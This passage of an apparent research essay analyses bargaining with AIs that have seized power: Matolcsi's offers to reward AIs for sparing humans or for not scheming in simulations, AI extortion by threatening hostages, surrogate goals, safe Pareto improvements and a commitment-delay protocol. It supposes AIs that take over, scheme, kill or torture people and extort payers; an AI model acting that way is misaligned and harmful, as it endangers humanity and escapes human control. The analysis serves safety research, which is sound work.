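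Matolcsi would make deals that this rule excludes. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he worries that an AI trained on human data might sincerely want to do something terrible to humans or other sentient beings. He would be willing to give it "quite a lot" if it bound itself not to do the things people object to most. But as with the fox-hunting AI, an AI that wanted a larger reward could adopt such goals or pretend to have them. A payer that can't tell which AIs are sincere must either leave the victims of sincerely cruel AIs unprotected or give other AIs a reason to become cruel.

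Matolcsi proposes deductions for people killed during the takeover, so that an AI can't kill most of humanity and then collect the full reward for sparing the rest. But if 10 planets correspond to eight billion lives, the AI loses one planet for every 800 million people it kills, so killing a million loses it only about a thousandth of a planet. Even a slightly better chance of taking over is worth far more to it. If 1 unit is a billionth of the universe, raising that chance by one in a hundred million is worth 10 units, as much as the whole reward. Greenblatt agrees that changing how an AI takes over would require far larger payments than changing what it does once it is in control.

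The minimum of 2 planets for leaving some people alive weakens the deductions further. An AI that has already killed 80 percent of humanity would get only that minimum, so it loses nothing more by killing most of the survivors. The payer could fix this by letting the reward keep falling toward zero, but then an AI that had killed nearly everyone would have little reason to spare the last few.

### Does the promise reward takeover?

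All these terms apply to an AI that has already taken over, so an AI that hasn't might decide to take over to qualify. The promise gives a paperclipper little extra reason to do so. If the universe is worth a billion units to it, a profit of 9 units for sparing humans adds less than a hundred-millionth to what it could gain.

The danger is greater with an AI that wants something limited, such as its own survival. Matolcsi offers such AIs special terms. He would guarantee the survival of one that takes over in a simulation and then hands power to a successor aligned with humans. One that only spares the humans would have a 50 percent chance of surviving, and one that harms them unnecessarily would have at most a 25 percent chance.

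Without a further rule, an AI that let its developers align it would lose its original goals and get nothing, while one that seized power and gave it back would be certain to survive. This would give an AI that suspected it was in a simulation a reason to take over, even if it might otherwise have expected to gain nothing by doing so.

Matolcsi guards against this by promising to reward restraint at least as well. If he sees a highly capable AI in a simulation deliberately choose not to scheme, he will save a copy of its code from before training changed its values, revive that copy outside the simulation, and give it at least as much as he would give an AI that took over and handed back power. Suppose an AI that cares only about surviving has a 30 percent chance of taking over successfully. It does better by not scheming if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that it is in such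 a simulation, even if it expects nothing from humans in the real world. It might expect something from them too, since Matolcsi thinks that if humanity succeeds, it should reward the AIs that worked for it with planets, or even percentages of the universe.

The payer could give away too much if it applied the rule too widely. If there were a hundred AIs that never schemed for every one that took over, giving each of them 10 units would use up the 1,000 units that a rescue is worth. Matolcsi therefore limits the rule to highly capable AIs that intentionally hold back. The payer has to distinguish them from AIs that were too weak to take over, and from AIs that were aligned all along and didn't need a reward. In a simulation, the payer might be able to tell by examining the AI's reasoning at the time.

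The rule also does little to restrain a paperclipper, because no one would offer it a reward as large as the universe it hopes to win. Matolcsi later conceded that even the special terms for AIs with limited goals would probably fail. Greenblatt had pointed out that if an AI is willing to give up so much to whoever might be simulating it, other civilizations will also make it offers, and humanity would have to compete with them. Rewarding restraint equally would still be worthwhile, since otherwise humanity's offer would favor the AIs that took over.

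## Can the bargaining be arranged so that failed threats do less harm?

Careful terms should reduce threats against humans, but some AIs may still make them, and people will suffer if the payer refuses and the AI follows through. Researchers who study conflict between AI systems have looked for ways to make such failures less harmful without settling who should give way. The payer could give AIs something harmless to threaten, the two sides could agree on a milder outcome in case they clash, or both could wait before their commitments become binding.

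### Giving the AI something harmless to threaten

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will aim their threats at it instead of at what the agent really values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the center in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post in 2017.

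Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a case in which Bob demands money from Alice by threatening to kill her. Alice changes her own goals so that she cares intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses to pay and he carries out that threat, she is still alive.

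A payer could similarly come to care about AIs destroying their own resources. The earlier extorter demands 100 units, spends 1 unit on making its threat and spends another 5 on carrying it out. The payer gives in 10 percent of the time, often enough to make the threat profitable. The table compares a threat to torture hostages with a threat to destroy 5 units of the AI's own resources, counting only what the payer valued before adopting the surrogate goal.

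| Result, in units | Threat of torture | Threat against the surrogate goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI's gain if the payer gives in | 99 | 99 |
| Payer's loss if it gives in | 100 | 100 |
| AI's loss if the payer refuses | 6 | 6 |
| Payer's loss if it refuses | 1,000 | 0 |
| AI's average gain | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Payer's average loss | 910 | 10 |

The AI does equally well either way, so a tiny advantage is enough to make it choose the harmless threat. For example, the payer could take the destruction of 4.9 units as seriously as torture that uses 5. The AI then doesn't need to create any hostages.

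Baumann points out that a surrogate goal doesn't prevent extortion. The payer still loses 100 units whenever it gives in, and the extorter becomes richer. But the payer can combine a surrogate goal with a refusal policy. In the earlier comparison, always refusing was better than always giving in only if fewer than one in ten extorters were stubborn enough to carry out their threats anyway. If nine in ten of the stubborn ones aimed at the surrogate goal, refusing would be better even if nearly every extorter were stubborn. However, an extorter that hasn't noticed the payer's refusal policy may not have noticed the surrogate goal either.

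The payer also has to take surrogate threats as seriously as threats against hostages, even though it knows that nobody will get hurt. If it gave in to surrogate threats only 5 percent of the time, the AI would lose an average of 0.75 units by making one, and would go back to threatening hostages. A payer that follows updateless decision theory might be able to avoid this without changing its goals, by adopting a policy of responding to surrogate threats as if it cared about what was threatened.

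The choice of surrogate goal matters too. A payer shouldn't waste effort preventing things that happen for innocent reasons, so Baumann suggests choosing something very rare, or caring about it only when someone uses it as a threat. The second option requires the payer to distinguish threats from trades, which is the baseline problem again. An AI might also threaten the hostages and the surrogate goal together. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate goal with no upper limit, so that an AI can increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger sphere instead of threatening the hostages as well.

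### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumors about him or to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers wanted each model to give in to the threat to burn money exactly as often as it had originally given in to the threat to spread rumors.

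Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the desired behavior, worked much better. So did splitting the task into three separate conversations, in which the model identified a money-burning threat, translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and then responded to the translation. The last conversation gave no sign that the original threat was harmless, so its harmlessness couldn't make the model less willing to give in.

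The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In situations where someone might burn money without threatening anybody, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned models.

These results suggest that developers can build the required behavior into an AI, at least when it can only give in or refuse and someone has already worked out which harmless threat corresponds to which harmful one. The models were old, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, and they needed special instructions not to give in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The experiments tested only how the target responds to threats, not whether an extorter would make the switch to harmless threats that would protect the hostages.

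### Agreeing on a milder way to fail

A surrogate goal is one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off however the original bargaining would have gone. In another example, two AIs could bargain as they otherwise would but, if they failed to agree, simulate a war and honor the result instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

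Oesterheld and Conitzer developed the formal theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). In their main example, two countries want the same desert, and each has an expert delegate decide whether to claim it. If both send armies, they fight a war and each gets −3. If only one sends an army, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. Either country could leave its army at home, but its neighbor could then invade.

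The two governments can improve on this by giving their delegates a joint instruction. Neither side will raise an army, but the delegates must bargain as if a clash between unarmed claims were as bad as a war. The delegates then face a choice with the same structure as before, so they should make the same decisions. Where they would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed claims, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. For instance, if each delegate claims the desert a quarter of the time, war would have broken out one time in sixteen, and the instruction raises each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. The governments don't need to know these probabilities to see that the instruction can't hurt them.

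The argument assumes that delegates ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that neither country can gain by telling its delegate to raise an army instead, if the countries can read each other's instructions and each instruction applies only when the other country has given a matching one. Sometimes one side can make the improvement alone. In another example, two robots share a resource, and one guards it because the other is tempted to steal. If the second robot's owner binds it not to steal, but still has it choose between projects as it would have before, the first robot stops guarding the resource and both owners are better off in every case.

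### Programs that renegotiate

An agent might still decline a safe Pareto improvement for fear of weakening its bargaining position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when agents would choose one. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In the paper's example, two people want to meet and can choose among three times. One time is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and the last is worth 1 to each. If each person expects the other to yield and submits a program that accepts only their own favorite time, they don't meet and both get nothing.

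A renegotiating program first works out what would happen if neither program renegotiated. If they would clash, it proposes an outcome that is better for both, and accepts it if the other program proposes the same one. Here, both could propose the last time. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player is willing to use some program of this kind if it is certain the other won't punish it for being open to renegotiation.

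The players might still disagree about which improvement to choose. To get around this, each program can list many outcomes it would accept, and the list can depend on the other program. Under further assumptions about what the players believe, each player is then guaranteed at least as much as in its least favorite efficient deal, but nothing better. A deal is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In the meeting example, both players get at least 1.

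DiGiovanni has since acknowledged that the other side has little to lose by bargaining harder under this method, because it is offered a fallback whatever it does. Offering the fallback only if the other side doesn't bargain harder seems to solve the problem, but he has yet to confirm this formally.

In the earlier price game, the AI could hold firm at 900 units and the payer at 101, and the humans died if both held firm. If the only possible prices are 101, 500.5 and 900, each side gains at least 100 from any deal, so the method guarantees each of them 100. Both would gain exactly 100 if the payer gave the AI 101 units and destroyed another 799 of its own. But if any price is possible, the payer gains nothing at a price of 1,000, so the method guarantees it no more than it gets if the humans die.

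Even then, a fallback could save lives. Whenever both sides are firm, the payer could give the AI 1.1 units and destroy another 998.8, and the AI could spare its humans. Each side would gain only 0.1 units, so neither would have much more reason to be firm than before. They would still clash about 64 percent of the time, but the humans would live. The payer would hardly benefit, because it would give up nearly as much as it thinks their lives are worth.

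### Why milder failures can encourage threats

Making failure less harmful can give both sides a reason to demand more. Suppose an extorting AI and a payer agree that the AI will drop its threat if the payer refuses. The AI keeps the 5 units it would have used for torture, so its threat becomes profitable when the chance of payment is above 1 percent, instead of 5.7 percent. The surrogate goal avoids this problem because the AI still has to destroy 5 units when the payer refuses.

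DiGiovanni considers two conditions that a payer might set before agreeing to a milder failure. The first is that the AI must demand no more than it would if the payer hadn't agreed. The second is that the AI must demand no more than it would have if it had known in advance that the payer wouldn't agree. An AI that would otherwise ask everyone for 50 percent could demand 60 percent from everyone because it expects most of them to agree, which would meet the first condition but not the second. Researchers haven't settled which condition is necessary.

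Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for improvements that leave the original incentives unchanged. The players bind themselves to real actions that depend on symbolic choices, which they then make, for example by writing them on paper. In a version of Chicken, this changes the payoff of a crash from −9 for each driver to −2. The other payoffs improve or stay the same, in a way that preserves each driver's preferences among risky choices. In randomly generated games, such improvements are considerably more common if the players can also pay each other.

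The price game has no such improvement, even if the players can pay each other or destroy resources. Its successful deals already divide all 999 units, so no change can make them better for both sides, and making only the failed outcome better changes the players' incentives. The fallback of 0.1 units changes those incentives very slightly. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that improvements exist in almost any game if an outsider will buy a contract whose value depends on the symbolic result. However, a payer and an AI in separate universes would struggle to find an outsider who could deal with both.

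The order in which an agent makes its commitments may also matter. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, if developers forbade an AI to change its values without human approval and a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He also suspects that surrogate goals work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. An agent that expects a later surrogate goal to redirect any threats has less reason to moderate its demands when it sets them. If he is right, a payer should adopt its surrogate goal before deciding how much to offer or what to refuse.

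The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out these methods. So far, it has found that the models mostly reason poorly about the subject, though they help with some tasks.

### Waiting before a commitment binds

An online proposal called the boomerang protocol is meant to make commitment races less dangerous by adding a delay. Everyone registers their commitments in a shared system that timestamps them, such as a blockchain or an international body. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, and its maker can withdraw it until then. The name comes from a variation on the game of Chicken in which a steering wheel thrown out by a driver flies back once, giving the driver a last chance to catch it.

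Before the period ends, each side submits a sealed decision about whether to keep its commitment. Only the side that committed later can make its decision depend on what the other side decides. In the price game, suppose the AI registers a demand for 900 units, and a second later, before seeing that demand, the payer registers a limit of 101. Without the delay, the humans would die, but the delay gives the payer time to notice the clash and submit a decision to withdraw its limit if the AI keeps its demand. The AI keeps its demand, so the price is 900 and the humans live.

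The payer could also ignore the order in which the two sides committed and hold firm, hoping to frighten the AI into withdrawing. The protocol makes this less tempting because both sides know who committed first, and only the side that committed second can safely avoid the clash.

Another rule lets the two sides improve on a hasty result. The later side can propose a new deal, and the earlier side can agree to withdraw its commitment if the new deal becomes binding. In Chicken, a driver who would otherwise have to swerve into a hedge could offer to admit defeat and pay the winner a little extra if both stop. This wouldn't help in the price game, since any other price would make one side worse off.

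The protocol still rewards committing first. The AI gains 899 units if it registers before the payer and only 100 if it registers after, so both sides have a reason to hurry. The rules are meant to limit this to a single race at the start, but any of them could create another race if designed carelessly. If agents could end the waiting period early, they would compete to do so. If they could submit their sealed decisions immediately, a quick submission would suggest that the sender meant to stand firm, so the protocol may need a minimum wait before anyone can submit. If new offers were allowed until the last moment, one side might reject a late offer in the hope of a better one and run out of time.

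An agent can also cheat by making an irrevocable commitment outside the system, or by announcing its decision publicly and having a trusted go-between submit the sealed version. The proposal's author expects the hardest part to be getting everyone to use the same system and keeping them from committing elsewhere. An AI that can rewrite its own code can bind itself without using anyone else's system.

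### Using these methods in the rescue deal

The boomerang protocol is hard to apply to most rescue deals because parties in different branches of the universe have no shared register or clock. They can't agree on who committed first, and neither can see the other's commitment before finalizing its own. Matolcsi's early deadline also leaves the AI little time to wait and reconsider. The protocol would be more useful to an AI and an alien civilization that could meet.

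The two sides can renegotiate without exchanging messages, but each has to know how the other would have responded to different programs. A payer might learn this by simulating the AI. An AI that has just taken over its planet can't simulate a mature superintelligence in return, so it may have to guess whether the payer has a fallback and what that fallback requires.

A surrogate goal needs less cooperation because the payer can adopt it alone, but it protects hostages only if the AI believes the payer has it. Suppose the payer gives in to 10 percent of threats against hostages, and the AI is 80 percent sure that the payer has the surrogate goal. To make harmless threats against that goal equally attractive, the payer has to give in to 12.5 percent of them, or 20 percent if the AI is only half sure. These higher rates would make extortion more profitable than before for an AI that was certain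 all along.

People usually infer what others value from their actions. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that this creates a dilemma, because an agent that never puts resources into its surrogate goal gives observers little reason to believe in it. He suggests that developers might build advanced AIs whose goals others can inspect. That would help an AI that could examine the payer's superintelligence, but an AI in another branch would have to infer the surrogate goal from general reasoning about what sensible payers do.

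The AI may also know better than the payer how many resources it would use to carry out a threat. Suppose the payer thinks torture would use 5 units, but the AI has found a way to do it with 3. If the payer gives in to either threat 10 percent of the time, threatening torture earns the AI 6.3 units on average, compared with 4.5 for the harmless threat to destroy 5 units. The payer can make the AI prefer the harmless threat by giving in to it 12 percent of the time, but this makes extortion more profitable. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, modeled this kind of uncertainty, in which only the threatener knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat.

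If there are many payers, they also need to coordinate their surrogate goals. Twenty civilizations might all care about the same hostages but adopt twenty different surrogate goals. An AI could then put pressure on all of them at once by threatening the hostages, while threatening to make a platinum sphere would worry only the civilization that had chosen that goal. They would do better to choose the same surrogate goal, but Baumann sees no obvious way for agents that can't communicate to settle on one, because the choice is arbitrary. Destroying one's own resources may be a more natural choice than making a sphere of a particular size, though nobody knows whether distant civilizations would agree.

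A surrogate goal also doesn't help against the industrial AI, which kills its humans because doing so saves it 1 unit. An extorter willingly gives up torture because torture uses resources and another threat would work just as well. The industrial AI would lose its 1 unit by sparing its humans, whatever else it could threaten. If it had also threatened to torture them first, a surrogate goal might lead it to destroy some of its own resources instead of torturing anyone. But its factories would still kill everyone unless the payer gave it more than 1 unit to let them live.
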